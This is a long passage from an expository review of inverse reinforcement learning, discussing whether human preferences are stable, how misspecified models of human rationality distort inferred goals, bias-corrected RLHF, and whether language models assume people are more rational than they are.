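All these methods assume that there is a reward function to find. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people tended to choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet many put a higher price on the second bet. Framing effects, such as the different answers to the disease problem, also cast doubt on the assumption that there is a reward function to find.

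If Slovic is right about Nora, she may want cake when she opens the fridge and want to be healthy when her friend asks, with no fact about which she really wants. Better data would not then help the observer, because there would be no true preference to find. Christiano thinks that progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the goal inference problem was badly defined than to solve it. Similarly, a reader who replied to Armstrong argues that unless a person is actually built from a planner and a reward function, no way of dividing her behaviour between the two is the true one, though some are more useful than others.

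Some philosophers reached a similar conclusion about language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who hears a stranger say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", and the stranger's behaviour fits both. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was right, not that the translator was missing evidence. Davidson also accepted that rival interpretations would always remain.

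People's judgements of their own values can be just as unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements change with trivial details such as the order of the questions. In Slovic and Tversky's study, some people changed their minds about which answer to the Allais problem was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences represent human values poorly, partly because people construct their preferences from other things they care about and cannot always compare those things on one scale. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards.

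People can still have stable preferences even if their answers to some questions are unstable. No change of wording would make Nora prefer gravel to cake, and de Font-Reaulx can be confident about the scorpion because a wish to stay unharmed does not depend on how the question is worded. Some apparent preferences also disappear once people understand the choice. Everyone who saw Tversky and Kahneman's combined gambles chose the better one, so the earlier choices look like mistakes by people's own standards.

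A machine could also work with a set of reward functions instead of one. It could act confidently where they all agree, and ask or leave things alone where they don't. It could then keep Nora's house free of scorpions without deciding whether she really wants the cake. It would still need normative assumptions to choose the set, but it would not have to assume that she has a settled preference about everything.

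### What would settle the question

No experiment can overturn the theorem, but experiments could show whether a few assumptions are enough to separate people's goals from their mistakes. One experiment could repeat Shah and colleagues' test with real people, using payments to set their goals. The observer would learn how people plan from some tasks, then try to infer what the experimenter was paying them for in tasks of a different kind. If the observer succeeded even when people made serious systematic mistakes, that would be good evidence that an observer can learn people's mistakes in one setting and correct for them in another. If the observer succeeded only within one kind of task, it would need new assumptions for each kind.

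Payments give people clear goals, so this experiment would not test whether they construct their preferences. To test that, researchers could take choices that change with the wording, show people both versions and the arguments for each answer, vary the order, and ask again some weeks later. If most people settled on the same answer whatever the order, an observer would have a stable preference to look for. If their answers still depended on which argument they had heard first, no single reward function would describe what they wanted in those cases, however much data the observer collected.

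## How far does a wrong model of rationality distort the inferred goals?

Even if people have settled goals, nobody has a perfectly accurate model of how they act on them. Every observer's model is therefore misspecified to some degree, meaning that it differs from how the person really behaves. Researchers disagree about how much this error distorts the inferred goals.

A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the goals behind it. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) explain in an essay on IRL that machine learning is good at predicting things that can be checked against data, but less good at inferring things nobody observes, such as a reward function. Suppose the Korean truck is on square 2 and the student walks there every day. One observer thinks he likes Korean food best. Another thinks he would prefer Lebanese food but doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider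 it. Both predict the same walk, so no record of these lunches can show which observer is right. But a machine that brought lunch to his desk would bring Korean food if it used the first observer's model and Lebanese food if it used the second's.

Steinhardt and Evans also worry about observers who see only a short stretch of each person's behaviour. Someone who spends every evening of exam week in the library may enjoy textbooks or may want a degree, and a week of data fits both explanations.

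### When watching is worse than not watching

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of rationality distorts the inferred rewards. They used simulated actors because checking an inference about a real person requires already knowing what that person wants. People could report their own rewards, but the biases that affect their choices might also distort their reports.

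The simulations start from the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to a rational actor equal to the value of his best action there:

V(s) = max Σ T(s,a,s′) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

Chan and colleagues turned this actor into a biased one by changing one part of the equation at a time.

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting actor |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of the best action | Chooses with noisy rationality | Makes random mistakes |
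| The probabilities T | Raises them to a power and rescales them | Thinks he has more or less control than he does |
| The probabilities T | Increases those of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Is an optimist or a pessimist |
| The reward R | Shrinks large amounts and gives losses a different weight | Has a bias modelled on prospect theory |
| The sum of present and future reward | Replaces it with something closer to the larger of the two | Cares mostly about the best moment |
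| The discounting | Lowers γ, stops after a few steps or discounts hyperbolically | Is short-sighted |

They tried these actors in 20 randomly generated MDPs, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, which gave 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched for 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Its score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that learned nothing would give each of the 64 functions the same probability and score 4.16.

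When the actor had some other bias, an observer that assumed noisy rationality with β at 10 did far worse than one that knew the bias, and sometimes worse than one that made no inference at all. The choice of model mattered much more than which bias the actor had. The same thing happened in a simulated driving task.

The lunch example shows how making an inference can be worse than making none. Suppose the student's true β is 1, and he is equally likely to want either truck. He takes one step from square 5. We then calculate the observer's average log loss for different values of β that the observer might assume.

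| β that the observer assumes | Confidence in the truck he steps towards | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no inference) | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.75 |

The student steps the wrong way 27% of the time. When he does, an observer who assumes a β of 2.5 is 92% sure of the wrong truck. These large errors outweigh what the observer gains when the student steps the right way.

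A systematic bias can distort the inferred goal much more. After ten days of watching the student give in to the smell of the Korean grill, the observer put the odds against his true goal at about 22,000 to 1 (a log loss of 10), while someone who had never watched him would give that goal a 50% chance.

Part of the harm that Chan and colleagues found therefore comes from overconfidence. An observer who sets β to zero keeps its prior, so a low enough β would have prevented results much worse than no inference, but the observer would also have learned little. Chan and colleagues held β at 10, so their comparison does not show how well noisy rationality would have done with a lower β.

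In many cases, the observer did better than one that assumed noisy rationality even when it knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength. It could also do better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating an actor who looked only a few steps ahead as one who discounted the future steeply, or the reverse. This is encouraging for adding biases to the planner, but the observer still has to know that the actor is short-sighted.

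### Mistakes that reveal what someone wants

Chan and colleagues found that when the observer knew the bias exactly, every type of bias except the one modelled on prospect theory had at least one setting that revealed more about the rewards than rational behaviour did. They had expected a perfectly rational actor to be the easiest to learn from.

In their driving task, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, and also wants to keep up his speed. The observer must infer which of four weights he gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight, so his driving reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if he cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if he cares a lot. Planning less far ahead makes him drive worse, but it also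 makes his behaviour depend more on what he wants.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight | Match between inferred and true rewards (1 is perfect) | Score when driving by the inferred rewards (1 is the best possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% | 0.350 | 0.86 |

With four possible weights, an observer would get 25% by guessing. The last two columns come from a second inference method, which Chan and colleagues started from the true rewards to help it find a good answer, so those figures probably make the method look better than it is. Even so, the bottom row shows that a poor match between inferred and true rewards need not ruin performance on the same task. The inferred rewards barely resembled the driver's, but driving by them still scored 0.86.

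In the random MDPs, the most informative biases after 30 steps were, in order, optimism, a setting of the "control" bias that made the actor underestimate his control, and noisy rationality with β at 10. The prospect-theory bias may have been the exception because it changes only the rewards. An actor with this bias behaves exactly as a rational actor with different rewards would, so the bias adds no new kinds of behaviour for the observer to learn from.

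These comparisons used the best setting of each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the rewards harder to infer. The benefit also depends on the observer knowing the bias. If the observer thought the short-sighted driver planned well, it would have to find another explanation for why he left the road.

### When a small error stays small

Chan and colleagues' warning about noisy rationality concerns a model that leaves out the actor's bias. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* what happens when the model is nearly right. If a tiny error could ruin the inferred rewards, improving the model might be pointless.

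Their first theorem shows that this can happen. For any task in which actions vary continuously, any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but whose inferred rewards are wrong by more than half the largest possible error, measured as a squared distance.

Suppose someone can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1 and wants it near 0. She is noisily rational, as the observer assumes, except that she is strongly drawn to an extremely narrow range of settings next to 1. She rarely lands in this range because it is so narrow, so the observer's model describes her behaviour almost perfectly. But each exact setting within the range is more likely than any exact setting outside it. If the observer sees only one setting and it falls in that range, the observer will conclude that she wants the dial near 1.

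Hong and colleagues regard this case as artificial, since the person has to be drawn to exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. Their second theorem describes when it cannot happen. It measures the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the true and the assumed probability of each action the person takes. If θ is the true list of reward weights and θ̃ is the inferred one, then on average

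(distance between θ̃ and θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

The theorem requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards as the reward weights change, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, this means that an action cannot become less likely as a weight rises and then more likely again. In the paper's example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them switch to vanilla.

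We can derive the formula by assuming that the observer has plenty of data and picks the weights θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable under its model. On average, no model can fit a person's actions better than the person's own probabilities do, and the observer's model with the true weights falls short of this limit by D. The inferred weights can therefore fit better than the true ones by at most D. Because of the curvature, the fit worsens by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃, so the true weights are at most √(2D/c) away from θ̃.

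The guarantee is weak when c is small, which happens when choices are very one-sided. Suppose a student chooses the Korean truck 50% of the time, but a slight error in the observer's model has the same effect as raising that to 51.5%. At β = 1, this changes the inferred difference between the trucks by 0.06 points. If he chooses it 98% of the time and the error has the same effect as raising that to 99.5%, the inferred difference changes by 1.4 points.

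Hong and colleagues also calculate how large D can be for two particular biases. If the person has wrong beliefs about what actions do, D is at most the error in those beliefs times

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)²

In the paper's grid tasks, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and γ at 0.98, this multiplier is 75,000. The theorem therefore shows that the error in the inferred goals grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of rationality, but it doesn't by itself show that the error will be small.

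The curvature condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is best when a reward weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. An observer who often sees someone go up could not tell which range the weight is in, and a small error in the observer's model could lead them to infer the wrong one.

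Their experiments are more reassuring, because small errors in the model of the actor led to small errors in the inferred rewards in every case tested. In simulated grids, the actors either underestimated how often their moves would go astray or were too short-sighted. In a game called Lunar Lander, where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the actors either misjudged the engines' power or had not finished learning to play.

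Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players did not allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer had to infer the position of the landing pad from play like this, using a model that mixed near-optimal play with the imitated human play. As the researchers increased the human share, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

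This is some of the only evidence on the question from real people, but the test was easy because the observer had to infer only one number and its model improved by moving straight towards the policy that generated the data. But a researcher who adds loss aversion to a model, for example, may correct one error while leaving another that used to cancel it out. The inferred goals could then become less accurate even though the model is more realistic.

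### Which wrong assumptions do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, summarise a mathematical framework for determining which errors leave the inferred goals good enough for a particular purpose. They treat reward functions as equivalent if, for example, they make the same actions optimal. An assumption about behaviour tolerates an error if the observer still infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. For each standard model of behaviour, they derived the exact conditions under which this happens.

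By this standard, an observer who assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about quite a lot. The observer treats the action that someone takes most often in a state as the best one. If that action really is the best in every state, the observer will infer rewards that make the right actions optimal, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula or the observer's β is wrong. A wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred rewards, which doesn't change which action is best.

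This tolerance ends when someone's most common action is a mistake. Examples are the student who gives in to the Korean grill nine days out of ten, the naive gym member, and most of the people who answered the 2,400-pound problems.

In the standard models, a mistake about how the person discounts the future or what his actions do distorts the inferred goals more. Suppose the Korean truck is two steps away and the Lebanese truck six. The student likes Lebanese food twice as much, but his discount factor γ is 0.7. Korean food is then worth 10 × 0.7² = 4.9 to him and Lebanese food 20 × 0.7⁶ = 2.4, so he goes to the Korean truck. An observer who assumes that γ is 0.95 concludes that he likes Lebanese food at most 1.23 times as much as Korean food. The observer can still predict this walk, but it has ruled out his true preference and may well choose the wrong food if it has to bring him lunch.

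Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), examines how much the inferred rewards differ from the true ones when the model is wrong, focusing on small changes to the observed behaviour and wrong values for parameters such as the discount factor. It concludes that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors, which seems to contradict Hong and colleagues.

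Much of the disagreement comes from how the two papers measure error. Suppose the student prefers Lebanese food by 0.02 points, so at β = 1 he should choose it 50.5% of the time. A faint smell from the grill makes him choose Korean food 50.5% of the time instead, so the observer infers a preference for Korean food of 0.02 points. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the two sets of rewards, which is only 0.04. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* ignores the scale of the rewards, because doubling a reward function leads to the same plans. By that measure, the observer has the student's preference exactly backwards. The mistake hardly matters if the machine is choosing his lunch, since he barely cares which he gets. It would matter if a machine pursued the inferred preference in a setting where the two options differed much more in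 value.

Chan and colleagues' results are compatible with Hong and colleagues', because they concern errors of different sizes. If the student wants Lebanese food, noisy rationality at β = 1 predicts a 27% chance that he steps west. If the smell actually makes him step west every time, D is 1.3, which is large, so under Hong and colleagues' theorem the error in the rewards can be large too. Their result supports improving a model that is already close to the truth, while Chan and colleagues show that the standard model may not be close.

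### More demonstrations and a cautious β

Collecting more data reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct a wrong model. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that separates the two. They consider a machine that chooses the environments in which it watches someone, then acts on the rewards it has inferred. Its loss is at most a constant multiple of

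(a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate) + ε

where ε is how far the person falls short of the best behaviour for their own true rewards. No number of demonstrations reduces ε.

Choosing environments well makes the first term shrink faster. In maze experiments with a correctly specified actor, the machine needed 20 demonstrations in well-chosen mazes to match what it achieved with 100 when it worked through the mazes in turn. If the model is wrong, choosing environments well gets the machine to the limit set by ε sooner but does not change that limit.

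When the only error is in β, ε grows with the square of the mismatch:

ε ≤ (true β / assumed β − 1)² × a constant

If the true β is 10% below the assumed one, the squared factor is 0.01, and if it is 50% below, the factor is 0.25, which is 25 times as large. The bound assumes that the person behaves like a noisily rational actor with slightly different rewards, and that these rewards are the same in every environment. This fits someone who has slightly misunderstood the task, but not the short-sighted student, who would seem to like whichever food was nearest, so their tastes would appear to change each time the trucks moved.

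In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong β in simulated grids. They chose four values of β, which produced behaviour from random to optimal, and tried every combination of true and assumed values. They repeated the experiment 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how closely the learner matched the probability that the demonstrator gave to the best action. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. The correct value mattered more as the data increased, but overall, underestimating β slightly was safer than overestimating it.

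The lunch calculation gives one reason for this. Assuming a β of 0.4 when the true value is 1 raises the log loss only from 0.58 to 0.62, while assuming 2.5 raises it to 0.75. The correct β still gives the lowest loss, though, so Bajgar and colleagues' finding that a lower value did better may depend on their measure of success or on the approximations in their method.

Under Villin and colleagues' formula, the opposite error, overestimating β, seems to do less harm. The squared factor is 1 if the observer assumes half the true β, but only 0.25 if it assumes double. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss that remains after any number of demonstrations, while Bajgar and colleagues measured actual performance with 15 or fewer. Villin and colleagues also reward the machine for acting somewhat randomly, so being too consistent counts as a loss. Skalse and Abate's result implies that, with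 enough data, a wrong β would not affect a machine that simply took the best action under the inferred rewards. A cautiously low β therefore helps mainly when data are scarce, and it offers little protection against systematic bias, which builds up over time at any β above zero.

### Biased feedback to language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on people's judgements. In a question by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If raters prefer the wrong answer, a reward model trained on their judgements will learn to score it higher.

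*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives each judgement its own β to reduce this effect. A language model estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and a formula turns a high probability into a low β, so the reward model learns less from that judgement.

A small calculation shows why β has to vary. Suppose raters choose the biased answer three times for every time they choose the sound one, and let d be the sound answer's score minus the biased answer's. The logarithm of the probability of these four choices is

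log σ(β₁d) + 3 log σ(−β₂d)

where σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), β₁ applies to the sound choice and β₂ to the biased ones. At d = 0, the slope of this expression is (β₁ − 3β₂)/2. The sound answer therefore ends up with the higher score only if β₁ is more than three times β₂. If every judgement has the same β, the majority wins whatever its value.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained with a fixed β gave the sound answer only about 1.7% of the time, whether β was 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. With a β that varied by judgement, the model gave the sound answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. When the raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the model trained with a varying β still gave the sound answer 53.5% of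 the time. On a smaller set with 21 test questions, it did so 49.2% of the time with a varying β and 9 to 10% with a fixed one.

The improvement depended on whether the judging model could identify the bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β version. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judging model where its scores were in the wrong direction.

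The method discounts biased judgements without learning anything from them, whereas in Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew how someone went wrong could use the mistakes as evidence. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias. This is easy for the question about Linda, which has a correct answer, but it would be much harder for a choice between cake and health. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and say they reinterpret people's choices only where many psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. Their raters were simulated, so it is still unclear how well the judging model would recognise bias in real feedback, where nobody has prepared a biased answer and a sound one for comparison.

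### Options that people never considered

An observer can also be wrong about which options someone was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, larger bag next to it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In the noisy-rationality formula, the robot's sum over options includes a bag she never considered.

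Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four simulated grids containing lava, with 24 trials of each kind. The median loss was zero for every kind, so the error usually did not change what the robot would do. The average loss was much higher when the robot imagined a better option than any the person had and overlooked some of the person's real options. The largest losses in this case were about ten times the largest loss from similar errors.

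In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although they could have avoided the lava by not going to the goal. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected such a route, so it misjudged how much they minded lava. This lowered its score by 0.666 in a task where the goal had a weight of 2.

They also prove that some of these errors can cancel out on average. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options. If the robot assumes the first set when the second is correct, the effect is exactly opposite to that of the reverse mistake, so the average harm is zero if both mistakes are equally common. But one mistake may be more common than the other. For example, a robot that knows a shop's full stock will tend to assume that shoppers considered more options than they did, because shoppers overlook things.

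### People who act in order to teach

Someone who knows that a machine is learning from him may change his behaviour to make his goal clearer. A student showing a robot which truck he likes might walk in a wide curve away from the other one. If the robot assumed he was just walking to the truck, it might infer that he enjoyed the longer walk. But if it assumed he was teaching when he was just walking to lunch, it could read too much into an ordinary step.

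Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when a robot does not know whether a person is teaching it. They prove that taking the person literally, as if he were not teaching, is more robust whenever he and the robot want the same outcome. A person who teaches a literal robot chooses actions that suit its interpretation, so the pair does at least as well as if he had not tried to teach. If he is not teaching, no robot can do better than a literal one. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a robot that wrongly expects to be taught. Experiments with data from people supported this result and showed that assuming people were teaching was a fragile choice.

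### Evidence from real people

An experiment that uses payments to set people's goals, like the one that could test learned planners, could also show how much these errors matter. It would need tasks in which people often look too few steps ahead or overestimate their control. One observer would assume noisy rationality, a second would include a rough model of the expected bias, and a third would ignore people's behavior and keep its prior over their goals. If the first observer did worse than the third with real people, Chan and colleagues' warning would apply outside simulations. If the first did only slightly worse than the second, the standard assumption would be good enough for such tasks.

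The same data could show whether predicting behaviour better leads to inferring goals better. Researchers could give the observer a series of models developed without access to the participants' goals, then compare how well each model predicted behaviour with how well the observer recovered the goals using it. If the two improved together, the result would support Hong and colleagues' optimism with a harder test than their own. If some models predicted behaviour better but led to worse inferences, the result would show that the problem Steinhardt and Evans describe arises in practice.

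For language models, researchers could ask people to compare answers quickly, then ask them again after they had seen the arguments and had time to think. A reward model trained on the quick judgements should predict the considered ones better with a varying β than with a fixed one. If it didn't, the method would be correcting the biases in its test questions but not those of the people whose feedback it is supposed to improve.

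## Should a machine model how people choose or how people interpret choices?

A machine could improve on noisy rationality by using a more accurate model of how people choose. It could instead copy how people interpret each other's choices, which theory-of-mind researchers try to describe. Machines built in these two ways would interpret choices differently wherever people misjudge each other.

Suppose Priya tells a colleague on Monday that she will finish a report by Friday. People usually underestimate how long their work will take, so an accurate model of how people plan would predict that she will finish the following week. Her colleague may simply conclude that she wants to finish by Friday and is trying to. A machine needs the prediction to schedule a meeting about the report, but the colleague's conclusion is enough for it to decide whether to silence her phone on Thursday.

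### How far people allow for each other's mistakes

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested whether people interpret choices as a rational model would. Participants ranked 47 choices between groups of candies by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked a particular candy. Other participants did the same with electric shocks.

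Suppose a rational observer watches someone choose between candies. Each candy is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 points to the chooser, who is noisily rational with β at 1. If he takes candy X over one other candy, the probability that X is worth 3 rises from 50% to 69%. If he takes X over a bag of two others, it rises to 78%, because he gave up more. Now suppose the options are shocks worth −1 or −3. If he takes shock X over one other shock, the probability that X is the milder kind rises to 69%. If he takes it over two others, the probability rises to only 57%, since almost anyone would take one shock over two.

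The participants' rankings correlated with those of the best rational models at 0.98 for candies and at least 0.90 for shocks. But choosing between candies gives people little opportunity to make mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how observers interpret bad choices. The food-truck experiments have a similar gap because they excluded paths that did not fit a rational agent.

Risky choices are a better test, because researchers can compare what observers predict with what people do. *Affect, Empathy, and Regressive Mispredictions of Others' Preferences Under Risk* (Faro and Rottenstreich, 2006) reports four studies in which observers expected others to be closer to risk-neutral than those people actually were. A risk-neutral person takes whichever gamble pays more on average. Observers correctly expected people to avoid risk in some situations and seek it in others, but underestimated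 both tendencies.

Hsee and Weber (1997) found a different error. Their participants expected others to seek more risk than they themselves did, for both gains and losses, even when accurate predictions could earn them money. The two results are consistent for gains, where most people are cautious, but harder to reconcile for losses, where people often seek risk. In Hsee and Weber's experiments, the error disappeared when participants had a vivid person in mind instead of an abstract one. People may therefore rely on a crude model of others mainly when they know little about them.

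Observers sometimes correct for a person's bias better than that person does. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes earlier studies in which observers predicted that someone would finish a task later than that person expected. Classmates also predicted exam scores more accurately than the students taking the exam, because they gave more weight to past results than to hopes. But the paper itself finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals. Observers may correct for only part of people's optimism.

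People also recognise some mistakes when they interpret behaviour. Participants in the study by Evans and colleagues rated temptation as a good explanation once they knew enough about the person's habits, and those in Alanqary and colleagues' study could tell which gem someone wanted after he had made it impossible for himself to reach it. People also expect more rationality from some agents than from others. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people treat language models differently from human opponents and expect the models to play rationally. People therefore seem to assume rationality only as a starting point, and depart from it when they have a reason to, though often not far enough.

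### The case for copying how people interpret

Jara-Ettinger suggests that theory of mind may work well because it only approximates how people choose. Everyday theories, like scientific ones, can leave out details that add little to predictions or explanations. Someone judging a stranger from a few seconds of behaviour has no time to work out how impatient the stranger is or how he feels about losses. If this is right, building every detail of human decision-making into a machine might not be worth the effort.

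Communication provides a stronger argument. People who want to be understood choose words or gestures based on how they expect others to interpret them. In Jara-Ettinger's example, a speaker who says "the big cat" instead of "the cat" leads listeners to suspect that there are two cats.

We can quantify this with the noisy-rationality formula. Suppose each word takes 1 point of effort and a misunderstanding loses 4 points. If there is only one cat, "the cat" is worth −2 to the speaker and "the big cat" −3, so at β = 1 he adds the extra word 27% of the time. If there are two cats, "the cat" has a 50% chance of causing a misunderstanding, which lowers its value to −4, so he says "big" 73% of the time. A listener who began with even odds and heard "the big cat" would be 73% confident that there are two. A machine that treated the extra word as random would stay at 50%.

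The speaker relies on the listener to reason in this way, so even an accurate model of how people choose their words has to include a model of how listeners interpret them. That doesn't justify treating everything people do as a message, since Milli and Dragan's results show that it is risky to assume someone is teaching when he may not be.

People may also be wrong about how a machine will interpret them. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a machine learner that estimates what its human teacher believes about it, including the teacher's biases. The learner uses this estimate to give the teacher feedback, which improved their interactions. Copying an ordinary human listener would not be enough, because the teacher may not expect the machine to interpret them as a person would.

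### The case for modelling how people choose

A helper that mistakes a person's error for a wish will help them repeat it, like a machine that buys cigarettes for a smoker who wants to quit. Suppose Priya always books her holidays to start the day after a deadline, then spends the first two days in the hotel finishing her work. A machine that treated this as a preference might book her a room with a larger desk to work at. If it accounted for her optimism about when she will finish, it could suggest leaving three days later.

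Jara-Ettinger points out that people know others forget things, lose patience and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. In his example, you are waiting in a coffee shop for a friend who doesn't arrive. You know that she is scatterbrained, so you first suspect that she got distracted or mixed up the date. Then you remember that the shop has another branch next to her office, and realise that she is probably sitting there, having also forgotten that there are two.

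Standard IRL assumes that everyone turns beliefs and desires into actions in the same way. But people recognise that two people with the same beliefs and desires may make different, equally reasonable choices, and they learn how particular people think. Jara-Ettinger considers this variety perhaps the greatest challenge in modelling theory of mind as IRL.

A machine that fully copied how people interpret choices would already allow for Priya's optimism and the friend's forgetfulness, so the perfectly rational actor is a simplification of how people interpret choices as well as of how they make them. The two approaches therefore differ only on errors that observers overlook or underestimate, such as those in the studies of risk. A machine that relied on human interpretation would misjudge people who make these errors in the same way that other people do.

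### What language models expect of people

Language models learn from text in which people both make choices and comment on other people's choices, so they could learn to model either how people choose or how people interpret choices. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested which of the two five language models had learned.

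The researchers tested prediction by asking the language models which gamble a participant would choose in each of the 9,831 pairs from Peterson and colleagues' experiment. They tested interpretation with the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues. The language models could not rank all 47 choices at once, so the models compared them two at a time, and the researchers built a ranking from the results. The table gives correlations for models that reasoned step by step before answering.

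| Language model | Predictions and people's choices | Predictions and the higher average payout | Interpretations of candy choices and people's interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

People's own choices correlated with the higher average payout at only 0.48. GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would follow the averages much more closely than they do, yet its interpretations of their candy choices almost exactly matched other people's. When the choices involved shocks instead of candy, its correlation with people's interpretations was 0.87, higher than its correlation with either of the main rational models. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were closer to human choices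 than its predictions for humans had been.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models share people's expectation that others act rationally. They recommend treating alignment with people's expectations and alignment with people's behavior as separate goals, and training a separate model for each. For example, a model that stands in for participants in an experiment should keep human mental shortcuts that an assistant should drop.

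The evidence about predictions is weaker than the table suggests. Choosing the higher average payout is a stricter standard than maximising expected utility, which allows for caution and predicted the majority's choice in 81% of the same pairs. Some of the models' error therefore comes from not accounting for caution. The answer format can also make a model look too certain even when it is right about the majority, such as when it answers "A" for a gamble that 60% of people chose. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers asked for percentages.

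Liu and colleagues did not ask people to predict others' choices between these gambles, which is the most important gap. Faro and Rottenstreich's results suggest that people's predictions would also lean towards the averages, but do not show by how much. The two tests also used different tasks, so they do not show how people or language models would interpret a badly chosen gamble.

### Newer language models

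Most later tests measure what language models choose for themselves. These choices matter for theory of mind because a machine could predict people by working out what it would do in their place. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) proposes that a machine should start with this method when it has no evidence about someone, then learn from experience.

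The results depend on the task. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that models which reason before answering maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini and colleagues (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often rational ones to questions about beliefs. A machine that put itself in Priya's place might therefore reproduce her preference for safe options but not her optimism about Friday.

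Models can make human-like choices on a different basis from people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between cheaper and better versions of products, and varied the context, for example by describing the purchase as a treat or as an ordinary replacement. As with people, every model chose the better version more often when the context suggested pleasure than when it suggested practicality, on average more than twice as often.

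Under the theory of human choice that the study tested, such a context should make buyers care more about quality and less about price. Across the ten models where this could be measured, both changes appeared in only 26% of model-context combinations. Such a model might correctly predict that someone will buy the expensive jam as a treat, but wrongly predict how he would react to a higher price. The study compared the models with a theory and earlier findings about people, not with new human choices between the same products.

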